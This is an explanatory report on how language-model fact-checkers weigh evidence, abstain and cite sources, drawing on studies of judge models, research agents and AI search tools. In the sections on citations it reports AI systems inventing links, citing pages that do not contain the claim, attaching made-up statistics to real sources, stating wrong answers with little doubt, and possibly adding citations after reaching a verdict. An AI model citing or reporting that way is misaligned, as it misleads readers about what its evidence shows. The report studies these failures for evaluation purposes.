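If the mayor's claim is read in cash terms, only the 40 years of paper accounts could still refute it. Suppose the probability *p* that some year before 1990 cost more than 12.0 million is 0.05, and that a search of newspaper archives has a 0.6 chance of finding such a year if there was one. Among 1,000 councils like this one, 50 would have had a costlier year, and the search would find it for 30 and miss it for 20. The search would also find nothing for the other 950. It would therefore come up empty for 970 councils, of which 20, or 2.1%, had a costlier year, the same as the formula gives.

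The table shows the result for other values.

| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| p = 0.2 | 18.4% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| p = 0.5 | 47.4% | 28.6% | 4.8% |

A checker can estimate *p* from similar cases. If 2 of 40 comparable councils with complete digital records spent more in cash terms in some year before 1990 than in 2025, that suggests a *p* of 0.05. To estimate *d*, the checker can run the same search on years with known answers, such as the ten most expensive years since 1990. If searching the newspaper archive turns up six of the ten, *d* is about 0.6.

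Ten years is a small test, and any true value of *d* from about 0.3 to 0.8 would be consistent with it. Across that range the answer falls from 3.6% to 1.0%, which makes little difference to the verdict. A mistake about *p* would matter more here, since raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the answer from 2.1% to 9.1%. Small errors in *d* become important when *d* is close to 1, because a search that misses one event in a hundred leaves about a tenth as much doubt as one that misses one in ten.

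The test could also mislead if older newspapers are harder to search than recent ones. *d* describes the search the system actually made, so it may be close to zero if the system never opened the archive, or searched only for "flood defences" when the reporters wrote "sea wall".

This explains when each practice is reasonable. Wikipedia's article on a person omits most true facts about them, so *d* is low for a minor detail, and silence is very weak evidence against it. Saeed and Razniewski were right not to count it as refutation. For the claim about sharks and vaccines, *d* is high because the story would have been news, so the lack of coverage is strong evidence against it. The closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is missing from a record as false, sets *d* to 1.

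A lack of evidence also helps or hurts people depending on what they claimed. Finding no evidence that an earlier year cost more helps the mayor, who claimed that none did, and hurts an opponent who claims that one did. A checker who has found no evidence can always accurately report "we found no evidence for this", but needs the formula to give a low number before reporting "this is false".

Thin evidence can hide errors too. In *LLMpedia*, the share of claims that the evidence did not settle rose from 4% to 43% as the articles moved away from the starting subject, while the share of refuted claims stayed below 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the evidence was thinning out and the model was not making more things up. The figures can't establish this, because the evidence would also leave an invented detail about an obscure subject unsettled.

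The judge model also marked some claims as refuted when they were not. A person rechecked 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia claims, 33 of each kind, and counted only 24 refuted claims. By this person's count, at least 9 of the judge's 33 refutations were wrong.

### Reports with a common origin

Two searches that find nothing count as separate evidence only if they could have missed the information for different reasons. Searching one newspaper's archive a second time with different software adds little if the relevant page was never scanned. Likewise, two searches that find something count separately only if their results could be wrong for different reasons.

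The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Reading the report then multiplies the odds by 4. Starting from even odds, five independent reports give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. Five copies of one report count only once, giving 4 to 1, or 80%. A judge that mistakes the copies for independent reports will estimate its chance of being wrong at about one in a thousand when it is really one in five.

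Most real cases fall in between. If the five reports go back to two independent origins, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. A copy can also add evidence if the copier checks the story first. Suppose one report is original and four newspapers each reprint 90% of true stories and 60% of false ones. Each reprint then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which brings them to about 20 to 1, or 95%. This assumes that each newspaper does its own checking. If all four rely on the same phone call to the press office, their checks count as one.

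A system can look for signs in the text that sources share an origin, such as identical phrases, the same unusual rounding, the same mistake or links to one press release. Sources can also share an origin without similar wording. If the finance department produced both the accounts and the press release, the two agree because the same people supplied the number. An auditor's report or the contractors' receipts would be better evidence.

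Hobbs and Hinson built this arithmetic into GauntletScore. It starts at even odds, multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence, limits how large any factor can be, and counts evidence with a common origin once. On a benchmark of 29,320 claims, its balanced accuracy was 79.51%, level with the best published score of 79.45%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims it accepted and the share of unsupported ones it caught. The benchmark supplies a text for each claim, so Hobbs and Hinson switched off the weighing of multiple sources. The result therefore doesn't show how well the rule for common origins works.

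The models that read the evidence may not be independent either. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) uses a jury of models and warns that two from the same family may agree on an unsupported claim. It also does not count votes from jurors whose searches returned nothing.

GauntletScore counts a claim as contradicted only when two of its models find a contradiction. On a sample of 2,992 claims, this rule led it to accept 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest model did alone, and to catch 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. That may be a good tradeoff for an editor who wants fewer false alarms, but a newspaper about to print an accusation may need to catch more of the unsupported claims.

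### Sources that disagree

Before weighing sources, a checker should find out whether they disagree. Suppose a newspaper reports that the city spent 11.5 million on flood defences in 2025, while the accounts show 12.0 million. The newspaper's figure matches the amount budgeted, so the reporter probably took it from the budget. Both figures would then be correct, one for planned spending and the other for actual spending.

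If the disagreement is real, the checker can compare the sources in three ways:

- Quality covers how often a source is right and whether it corrects its mistakes. A site's general reputation is only a rough guide, because a good newspaper may print a press release with few changes.
- Date can favour either source. An audited figure should replace the provisional figure published six months earlier. But minutes taken at a meeting in 1974 are usually better evidence of what the council agreed than a history written in 2010.
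- Closeness to the event favours a ledger over an article about the ledger. People close to an event may also have the most to gain from a particular version of it, so a checker has to consider their motives too.

A fact-checker can express the result as odds. If the claim starts at even odds, the audited accounts multiply the odds by 20, and a former official's contrary statement divides them by 4, the result is 5 to 1, or about 83%. The factors are judgements, and two careful people could choose different ones. The calculation is still useful because it shows where they differ.

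### Evidence that contradicts what a model learned

A judge model also draws on its own memory when it reads the evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested what happens when memory and evidence conflict. They asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident if it always gave the same verdict. They then gave it evidence that contradicted its answer. This evidence was true if the model had been wrong and false if it had been right. GPT-4o produced the false evidence by changing names or meanings in the original text.

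The claims included 10,866 from three fact-checking collections and another 3,995 true claims that the models had got wrong without evidence. Those 3,995 were about events in 2024 and 2025, after every model's training had ended. The table covers the cases where the model was confident.

| Model | Kept a right answer despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong answer after true evidence | Accepted true evidence about a new event |
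|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 72% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% | 95% |

None of the seven models corrected even half of its confident errors when given true evidence, though all of them corrected a larger share of the errors they had been unsure about. Llama 3 8B gave up 70% of its right answers when shown false evidence, but only 31% of its wrong answers when shown true evidence. Part of that gap may come from the test material, because GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict the facts, whereas the true evidence may have been less direct.

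The last column is hard to interpret because every claim about a new event was true. A model that answered "supported" to everything would have scored 100%, so Llama's 95% may show that it accepts most claims as true.

A model's accuracy without evidence was a poor predictor of how well it handled conflicting evidence. Qwen3-32B was right about 88% of the claims from memory but only 45% after reading false evidence, while DeepSeek-v3 fell less, from 64% to 45%. Resisting false evidence is not obviously a good trait in a fact-checking model, though. A model that relies on its memory over a document does well only when its memory is right, and it has no memory of last week's council meeting. A reasonable compromise is to search again when memory and evidence conflict.

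Sun and colleagues tried a different remedy. Their system asks the model several times with the evidence and several times without it, then uses the more consistent set of answers, with some preference for those given with the evidence. Averaged over true and false evidence, its accuracy was 57% to 63% across six models. This is not far above a coin toss, but it was the best or close to the best of the methods they compared.

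Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, compared the effects of several kinds of damage to evidence. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article without the sentences that gave away the verdict. With intact English articles, Llama 3.1 8B correctly refuted 80% of false claims. Removing 40% of the sentences, starting with the most relevant, reduced this to 56%. Changing details in the same share of sentences reduced it to 22%, and changing details in 70% reduced it to 17%. Altered sentences look like ordinary evidence, whereas a model may detect the gap left by a missing sentence.

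In these tests the model received only the altered article and had nothing to compare it with, so a verdict that followed the article was a fair reading of the evidence. A judge with several independent sources could notice if one disagreed with the rest.

The language of the evidence also mattered. With intact articles, the same model refuted 25% of the false claims in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Machine-translating the claims into English raised these rates to 64% and 51%. Both models in the study were small, and larger ones are probably better at Greek and Romanian.

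### Verdicts within a day

RealTiCheck searches the web for news about a claim, uses language models to judge whether each article supports it, and combines the results. On existing test collections it reached a macro-F1 of 0.81, higher than comparable earlier systems.

Arya and colleagues found that using only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. Removing irrelevant articles therefore helped more than removing less reputable publishers. This fits Usmanova and colleagues' finding that poorly chosen passages can make a strong model's verdicts worse.

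Setting a threshold for the share of articles that must support a claim often worked better than taking a majority vote. Suppose RealTiCheck finds eight articles and three support the claim. A majority vote gives "does not support", and so does a threshold of 75%, but a threshold of 25% gives "supports". A low threshold can make sense for recent news because many articles on a subject don't mention the claim at all, and a majority vote counts them against it. But the three supporting articles may all be copies of one agency report, and a low threshold makes it easier for such copies to decide the verdict.

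Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with RealTiCheck's:

- With a threshold of 75%, fact-checkers agreed with 88% of the "supports" verdicts.
- With a threshold of 25%, the F1 score for the "supports" verdict was 0.83. This score combines the share of "supports" verdicts that were right with the share of supported claims that the system found.
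- On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the F1 score was 0.87.

The threshold can therefore change with the situation. Arya and colleagues suggest avoiding false positives in routine work and finding as many relevant claims as possible during high-stakes events.

This test is more realistic than most because the fact-checkers worked with the evidence that existed at the time. It therefore measures agreement with their conclusions, some of which may have been wrong. The scores also cover only the "supports" label. How good 0.83 is depends on how many claims the fact-checkers supported. If they supported 70%, a system that always answered "supports" would score 0.82.

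### Declining to decide

Abstention means declining to call a claim true or false because the evidence doesn't settle it. When to abstain depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with withholding a right one. Suppose a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm. If the judge is right with probability *q*, the expected harm is 9 × (1 − *q*) from publishing and *q* from abstaining. The two are equal when *q* is 0.9, so the judge should publish only when *q* is above 90%. A newsroom that considers the two mistakes equally bad would set the threshold at 50%.

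A model's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether it is right, so a system also needs to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. For question answering, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Someone can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so false context, such as a forged set of accounts, can still be sufficient.

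Using this definition of sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples. Joren and colleagues used it to sort the questions in three collections by whether their context was sufficient. They found that larger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the context was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models often answered wrongly or abstained even with sufficient context.

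Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict for many purposes, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. They could have learned the answer in training, or could combine partial evidence with what they had learned. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency rating with the answering model's confidence and used a small model to decide when to abstain. Among the questions that were answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

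The case for strictness is stronger in fact-checking, because a right answer from memory may satisfy somebody who only wants the answer but gives the reader of a fact-check nothing to examine. How much evidence is enough also depends on the verdict. One costlier year in the ledgers is enough to refute the mayor's claim, but a verdict of "supported" needs figures or good indirect evidence for every earlier year. A system should therefore rate the evidence separately for each verdict it might give.

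Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether models would abstain from a fact-checking verdict by giving them 300 AVeriTeC claims with only passages that annotators had written about other claims. A 9-billion-parameter judge model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the claims (14%), and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 21 (7%). Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts were correct, so the models may have relied on memory, or some of the passages may have been relevant by chance.

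Other verdicts were plainly baseless. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", one passage mentioned React 365, a prank website that had published a different story. The system that checks quotations treated this as proof that the claim came from a prank website and refuted it. The quotation was real and had passed every step of the procedure.

Models can also abstain when they should not. One claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime, the court and the eight-month sentences but did not name the men. The smaller judge returned "supported" and called the missing names a minor gap, while the larger one returned "not enough evidence" because of them. The larger model followed its instructions more literally, since they asked for evidence of the whole claim, but the annotators had accepted the match. Many verdicts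 depend on this sort of judgement, which may be one reason no system in AVeriTeC's second shared task scored above 0.1 on the "not enough evidence" and "conflicting" classes.

### Larger models, repeated votes and several roles

The same study compared three ways to use more computing power to reach a verdict. Each was tested on the same 300 claims with the same evidence, a mix of the annotators' answers and passages about other claims. Of these claims, 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. In the table, a definite verdict is any verdict other than "not enough evidence".

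| Procedure | Right verdicts out of 300 | Definite verdicts | Share of definite verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30 billion | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Five votes by the 9-billion model | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Several roles, all by the 9-billion model | 164 | 166 | 78% |

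The smallest model got the most claims right on its own, mainly because the larger ones abstained so often, but it also gave more wrong definite verdicts. Compared with the larger Qwen model, it gave 35 more right definite verdicts and 22 more wrong ones. If abstaining does neither good nor harm, the larger model is the better choice when a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. Most fact-checkers would probably say it does.

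The researchers asked the 9-billion-parameter model about each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took a vote. Voting gained 3.3 points over a single reading but took about five times the computation. It also changed the verdicts on 8% of claims from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so a difference of a few points between two systems may be mostly noise.

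In the version with several roles, one model acts as an advocate and quotes evidence for or against the claim. A challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing what it is meant to show. The code accepts a quotation only if it appears in the evidence and the auditor reads it the same way as the model that proposed it. This procedure abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the single judge had got right.

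It worked better as a second opinion. When its verdict replaced the judge's only on claims where it reached a verdict, the total rose from 186 to 195, almost the same as the vote's. Across six combinations of models, these replacements overturned about 4% to 5% of correct verdicts.

The choice of auditor affected the outcome most. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models proposed the quotations. Larger auditors were no more reliable, and using an auditor from another company's model family did not make the errors more independent. The Gemma model and the larger Qwen model were both wrong on 124 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Agreement between models from different companies may therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems, because the models can make the same errors.

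These results do not show that small models are better judges in general, because the researchers developed the instructions on the 9-billion-parameter model, compressed all the models to fit on one machine, and switched off step-by-step reasoning. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 handled conflicts between memory and evidence much better than the smaller versions. Larger models tended to abstain here, the reverse of what Joren and colleagues saw in question answering, so the tendency to abstain probably depends on the task and the instructions as well as on size.

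Combining models helps most when each is weak. GauntletScore runs two cheap models and calls an expensive general-purpose one unless both cheap ones find the claim supported with high confidence. It beat the cheap models by 1.7 and 2.2 points. It beat the expensive model alone by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The two cheap models decided 20% of the claims on their own, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right.

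*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on PolitiFact's ratings, with and without reasoning, web search and a curated set of article summaries. According to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 in macro-F1 from memory. Even those with reasoning and web search did poorly, and the curated evidence helped more than a smarter model did. But someone has to curate that evidence, which is much harder for a claim nobody has investigated yet.

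## Reporting the verdict and its sources

A reader who sees only the word "refuted" beside the mayor's claim about flood spending cannot tell what the system refuted. It might have found that 2008 cost more after inflation, or it might have taken the mayor to mean construction alone. To check the check, a reader needs answers to five questions:

| What the reader needs to know | Answer for the mayor's claim |
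|---|---|
| How did the checker read the claim? | Construction and upkeep together, in every year since 1950, both in cash and in 2025 prices |
| Which passages does the verdict rest on? | The flood defence lines in the accounts for 1990 to 2025, with page numbers, and the price index |
| Where do they come from, and from when? | The council's finance department, which published one set of accounts a year |
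| What did the checker look for and not find? | Any yearly total before 1990; a search of newspaper archives found only the approval of a river wall in 1974 |
| What would change the verdict? | A ledger with a figure above 12.0 million would refute the cash reading; cutting the 2008 figure from 9.5 million to below about 7.7 million would undo the refutation in 2025 prices |

A list of links alone answers only the second question, and often fails to do even that, because a link to 200 pages of accounts does not identify the relevant passage. The answer to the fourth question lets a reader see that the checker never searched for "sea wall" and then run that search.

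### What fact-checkers ask of software

Professional fact-checkers want automated tools to give enough detail for others to repeat a check. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents in June and July 2024, and nine raised this need. One from Poland wanted readers to be able to follow every step, down to the page of the database. Some avoided paid tools because their readers could not use them to repeat the work. To meet this need, an automated system would need to list the sources it looked at and the search terms it used, and explain why it kept some sources and dropped others.

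The fact-checkers also wanted the tool to show the exact part of the evidence, such as a paragraph or a few frames of video, since they would open each source anyway. They preferred court records, official statistics and original recordings, whereas automated systems mostly use news articles, Wikipedia and earlier fact-checks. When they can't find enough evidence, they phone somebody who might know, so a tool that identifies the missing fact is more useful to them than one that only returns "not enough evidence".

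Several fact-checkers did not find a confidence score useful on its own. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" asked one. Another would have welcomed a reason for the doubt, for instance that the key figure came from a scientist with several retracted papers. Unlike a percentage, such a reason gives the checker something to investigate.

The interviews covered only ten people, in English, and concerned tools that agents have since overtaken. But the requests these people made depend little on the technology. An agent can already meet some of them by saving a log of its searches. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper on research agents, argues that a log is not enough, and that each key claim should link to its own evidence, with any contradictions left visible. A reader given only a log of 30 searches would have to work out which three pages mattered.

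### Citation precision and recall

Two scores measure how well a text's citations support it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support.

Suppose a fact-check has eight sentences and ten citations:

| Sentences | Citations | Citations that support their sentence | Fully supported sentences |
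|---|---|---|---|
| Three with one good citation each | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One with two citations that each support half of it | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One with a good citation and an irrelevant one | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One with a citation that supports only part of it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One with two irrelevant citations | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One with no citation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total: eight | 10 | 7 | 5 |

Precision is 7/10 = 0.70, and recall is 5/8 = 0.625. Either score can be high while the other is low. A text with ten sentences and one perfect citation has precision of 1 and recall of 0.1. A system that attaches every page it found to every sentence may get high recall, but the reader has to open all the pages to find the right one.

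The scores also depend on how a study treats borderline cases. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, counts a citation as good if it supports some key points of the sentence. Under a stricter rule, the citation in the example that supports only part of its sentence would fail, and precision would drop to 0.60. The scores also depend on which sentences need a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* does not require citations for introductions, transitions, or summaries of claims already cited. Scores from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

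The best-known early measurement is *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), which had people judge cited answers from four search engines. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the statements they were attached to (precision), with a range of 63.6% to 89.5% between engines. The share of statements fully supported by citations (recall) was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI. Those products are now out of date, but later studies have found similar gaps between statements and the sources cited for them.

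### Links that lead nowhere, or to the wrong page

The most basic fault is a link to a page that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links given by ten models and research agents. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links did not open. Between 3% and 13% of all links also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the model had probably invented them. A few may have been real pages that the archive missed.

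Software can largely fix this fault. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. In a sample of these, however, nearly nine in ten were live or merely blocked. But a working link does not show that the page supports the sentence that cites it.

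In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes the test. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, making 1,600 queries. The tools had to supply the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

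The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. Some tools linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the originals, which makes it harder to see where an article came from. Most people don't use these tools to trace excerpts, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers also block the tools from reading their sites, so a tool can't always be faulted for failing to find an article, but it still shouldn't name the wrong one.

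### Pages that do not contain the claim

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covered ordinary news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them. Some answers cited a page that did not contain the claim, and others gave no source or credited an organisation without linking to it. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

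Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, described many of the references as "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but do not support the text. Perplexity listed 19 links under one answer about the earthquake in Myanmar but referred to only three of them. In another answer, it found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and wrongly reported that the broadcaster said he had not.

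The broadcasters were not neutral, because they were judging how other companies' products treated their own journalism. Each question also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. The EBU and BBC suggest that this instruction may have led Gemini to credit broadcasters it had not used. The 72% is therefore probably higher than it would be for ordinary questions.

Medical answers have the same weakness. SourceCheckup, an evaluation published in 2025, tested whether the sources that models cited supported their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, the evaluation found that valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing.

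The 2026 audits cover agents that search many times and write long reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions. Software paired each citation with its sentence and fetched the cited page. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table gives the share of citations that passed each test for six of the models.

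| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Almost every link worked and most pages were on the right subject, but between a quarter and three-fifths of the citations failed the factual check. A reader who only skims the cited page will not notice the problem.

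The test was harsh in two ways. A citation failed if the judge was uncertain, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Some failures therefore involve sentences that the citation was not meant to cover. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may well do better.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls an agent could make. When the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers think models confuse facts from different pages after reading many. Longer reports may also have more uncited sentences before each citation, which would lower the score under the software's rule. Either way, an agent that searches widely to check a claim needs a separate final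 pass to compare each sentence with the page it cites.

Other audits have produced both higher and lower figures. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites one that classified about 11% of 98,020 individual claims as insufficiently supported. Short search answers probably give a model fewer chances to mix up its source pages than long reports do, but the two studies also divided the text differently.

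### How a citation gets lost

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in three open-source research systems to the step that caused them. In these systems, one model summarises pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a model called the orchestrator assembles the final report. Over 20 research requests, citation recall was 58.7% for the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent, and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

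They compared what each model wrote with what it had received, and sorted the errors into four kinds:

- The sentence has no basis in anything the model received.
- The sentence is faithful to a note, but the note had no source.
- The sentence is faithful to a note with a source, but the model left the citation out.
- The sentence combines several sources, but the model cited too few of them.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports had no basis in the material. The rest were sentences that matched the system's notes but had lost their citations. Most errors (84.7%) arose when the orchestrator wrote the report. In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, 95% of the errors had no basis in the material, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Recall alone does not distinguish these two kinds of error, although omitting the citation for a true sentence does far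 less harm than attributing a made-up number to a respectable source.

A software judge sorted the sentences and agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample of 50, so the breakdown is approximate.

Hirsch and colleagues then added one instruction to AI-Q's orchestrator, telling it not to use information without citations. On 50 requests, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, with no loss in report quality. Giving the orchestrator extracts from single pages instead of notes worked about equally well. The standard errors were two to four points, so some of this gain could be due to chance, but both changes are easy to make.

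### Supporting, reliable and used

A source can support a sentence without being reliable, and even a reliable source that supports the sentence may not be the one the model used. Precision and recall measure only support. If the mayor's press office publishes "the city has never spent more on flood defences", a system can repeat the sentence, cite the press release, and score 1.0 on both measures, even though the only evidence is the mayor's own claim.

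The audits found many unreliable or unsuitable sources. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites a 2026 study in which 71.4% to 86.3% of the sources that assistants cited were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. EBU and BBC's evaluators found an eBay listing cited in an answer about Chinese exports, and satirical columns cited as fact. A reliable source can also be wrong for the question. For medical questions, *When fluency outpaces provenance* asks whether the study's design, date and population fit the reader's case, so a good trial in adults may be a poor source for a child's dose. Any judgement of reliability needs its own evidence, so a system can at most state where each source comes from and why the system accepted it.

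Finding out which source the model used is harder. Some systems write the text first and add citations afterwards. Suppose a model concludes that the mayor is right from a remembered headline about record flood spending. It then searches for a page to cite, finds the 2025 accounts, and attaches them to the sentence "The city spent 12.0 million in 2025". The citation is accurate, but the verdict came from the headline. One way to detect this is to change the evidence. If the model still answers "supported" when the accounts show 8.0 million for 2025, it wasn't relying on them. Models behaved this way in the experiments with evidence that contradicted their memory.

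One could reply that this doesn't matter, because the reader needs nothing else if the cited passage settles the claim. A proof is no worse because the mathematician guessed the theorem first. People work this way too. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that after almost six years in the job, the mind processes misinformation "quite quickly". Another said that research can be chaotic, while the published article takes the reader through it step by step.

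That is right for claims that a single passage can settle, such as the amount spent in 2025. It fails for the claim that 2025 was a record, for two reasons. First, the verdict depends on 75 other years, and an accurate citation for one year doesn't show that the system checked the rest. Second, a system that searches for pages supporting its verdict will usually find some. If eight pages contradict a claim and two support it, a system that has already reached a verdict can cite only the two, with perfect precision and recall. A citation added afterwards can therefore be good evidence for its own sentence while giving little evidence that the system considered everything it found.

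The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how closely an explanation must match what the tool did. Three wanted an explanation readers could follow, even if the tool worked differently. Another worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

Designers can narrow the gap by having program code pick the verdict from accepted quotations, as in the system described earlier. The quotations are then the reason for the label, because the code uses nothing else, but the models could still have selected them to support a predetermined verdict. Comparing a report with the log of what each model received, as Hirsch and colleagues did, also helps, but it shows only which sources a model could have used, not which ones affected the verdict.

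### Whether readers open the sources

Citations protect readers only if somebody follows them. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, covering nearly 69,000 Google searches, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked a link in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users* reports that they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that people can settle quickly, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

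Surveys are more encouraging. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covered 27 countries and territories, 9% of people used chatbots for news. Among them, 42% said that they always or often click through to the original source, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. In the whole Reuters Institute sample, 4% said that they do so, compared with 19% for search engines.

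The 42% and the 1% measure different things. People tend to overstate their good habits, those who get news from chatbots are unusually interested in news, and someone who "often" clicks may open only one link in ten. The survey does suggest that chatbot users who click are often checking the answer. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% of them click to verify facts and 43% to look into the source.

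Allaham and Diakopoulos found that ChatGPT cited 14.7 sources per answer on average, and the other three tools between 7.3 and 8.4. At two minutes a page, following every link in a typical ChatGPT answer would take about half an hour. An ordinary search may not turn up the same pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit of 55,393 queries in which nearly 30% of the websites cited in Google's AI summaries were missing from the first page of results shown with them.

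Even people who check sources may check the wrong thing. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, some doctors felt reassured after looking at the reliability and methods of a chatbot's references. That check would catch a bad source, but it could easily miss the fault that Onweller and colleagues found most often, citing a relevant page that doesn't contain the stated fact.

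### How machine fact-checks affect belief

There is little evidence on whether a machine's explanation helps readers form accurate beliefs. Warren and colleagues review three experiments. In one, explanations that highlighted influential words or showed similar examples did not change people's judgments of how true a news story was, or whether they meant to share it. But the explanations did make people more likely to follow the system when it was wrong. In another, examples did not help people predict whether a claim was true. In the third, explanations written in ordinary sentences helped members of the public spot false information but did not help journalists.

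All three studies tested older systems that did not write a full fact-check with sources, so they are a weak guide to current agents. The result about people following wrong answers is the most worrying, because a list of citations could have the same effect on readers who never open them.

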